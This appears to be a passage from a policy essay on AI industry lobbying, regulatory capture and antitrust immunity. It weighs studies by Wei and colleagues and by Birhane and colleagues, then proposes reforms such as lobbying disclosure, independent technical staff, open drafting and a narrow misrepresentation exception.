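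In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout objected that AI companies were asking for a regulator that dealt only with AI, a bar on state laws, and immunity from the laws against collusion. In her view they had a strong financial reason to ask, because "new regulatory regimes are far easier to control than old ones". She would rely more on ordinary liability for harm, enforced by state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, so that a company that captured a federal agency would still face other enforcers. She also argued that companies do not need to collude to share safety information.

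Teachout accuses the largest companies of wanting a legal system they can control. The narrower accusation that they want rules smaller rivals cannot afford doesn't fit the state laws well, because the laws' most expensive duties fall only on large developers. The Illinois bill that Anthropic and OpenAI supported, for example, would impose a yearly cost on them but not on start-ups.

But a law that binds only large companies can still hurt a large rival that has done less safety work. In an earlier study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want to write their existing practices into law so that competitors would have to match them and the large companies would avoid new compliance costs.

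Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed its effects on competition, and two of those doubted that companies were trying to build barriers to entry. One doubted it because developers had yet to turn their products into successful businesses, which is no longer a good reason. The other thought regulatory barriers mattered little when a training run could cost a billion dollars. That may be true for a rival building a frontier model from scratch, but much less so for a small company that adapts another company's model.

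In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a way for industry to influence policy. They worried that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would shape later regulation, and the state laws did adopt the same basic design. This does not prove regulatory capture, which Wei and colleagues define as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest. Most of their interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before any of the three state laws existed, so they are better evidence of what experts feared in 2024 than of what companies do now.

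Newer work also finds more pressure against regulation than for it. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 news articles about the negotiations over the EU AI Act and summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. Efforts to control the public narrative were among the most common, especially with the claim that "regulation stifles innovation". News articles show what journalists noticed, which may differ from what changed a law, and none of the four events concerned an American state. The researchers cautioned, in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, that they could not show that attempts at capture had caused citizens to lose democratic influence.

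If the main danger is that companies talk governments out of regulating, narrowing the immunity would do little to prevent it. A company that helps defeat a safety bill may leave the public less safe, but it usually doesn't shut out any competitors, so nobody would have an antitrust claim.

### Reforms that leave honest lobbying immune

Stronger lobbying disclosure would show who asked for what. It might have revealed which companies, if any, asked New York to drop audits from the RAISE Act. Disclosure can also show how often officials meet with industry. One expert told Wei and colleagues that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Requiring companies to identify the groups they fund would also expose front groups like the railroads', without a court having to judge whether the groups' arguments were true. This requirement would need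 some protection for unpopular groups, which, as Elhauge notes, sometimes speak through others to avoid persecution.

Most of the experts interviewed in 2024 doubted that transparency requirements alone would curb industry influence. A legislator who learns that Anthropic suggested a clause still has to judge whether the clause is good.

Independent technical staff would help agencies check companies' claims. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) attributes the risk of regulatory capture in AI partly to regulators knowing less than the industry. A government engineer with access to a developer's model could rerun its filter test and catch a false result before the agency wrote its rule. A rival with a different method would then keep its market, whereas an antitrust suit could at best compensate it years later.

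The government would have to fund these jobs itself because, according to Wei and colleagues, companies already help pay for some of its technical posts. It would also have to pay well enough to keep staff from leaving for the industry. Even excellent staff could not make a legislature take their advice, and they could not control what companies agreed in private.

Open drafting would let smaller developers and outside researchers object before a text was settled. One of the 2024 interviewees thought the stage before a formal proposal might be the most important, because it determines what the draft law looks like. A legislature could publish any text a company submits, name the company, and invite replies. Universities and civil society groups already supply evidence in federal comments, which suggests they would have something useful to add. But large companies can afford to attend every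 meeting, and wider consultation takes time.

Public hearings would not have helped Indian Head, because it lost the vote inside a private association, so private bodies need open procedures of their own.

None of these reforms would compensate a rival that lost business because a company lied. A clear misrepresentation exception would, and either Congress or the Supreme Court could create one. It could cover a company that knowingly gives an agency a false statement of fact that changes the agency's decision. Speeches, forecasts and the lobbying of legislators would stay immune. Merck argued that other laws punish such lies better, but Elhauge points out that restraining competition can be so profitable that ordinary penalties do not deter it. One more month without a competing mumps vaccine was worth about ten times as much to Merck as the maximum penalty for a first violation under the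 three state AI laws.

An exception for lies told in hearings about a single company would miss most technical standards for AI. But if the exception applied to every statement about a proposed rule, competitors would search each other's submissions for mistakes to call lies, and courts would have to work out why an agency made its decision. A reasonable compromise, close to the FTC's reasoning in *Unocal*, would cover rule-making only when the agency had to rely on the company for a fact that records can confirm or disprove. This would include a false report of a filter's results but not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

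Such an exception would not help a small developer whose rivals told the truth and persuaded a legislature to require a test the developer could not afford. The developer would probably have no claim under Wu's approach either, and would have to ask the legislature to change the law.
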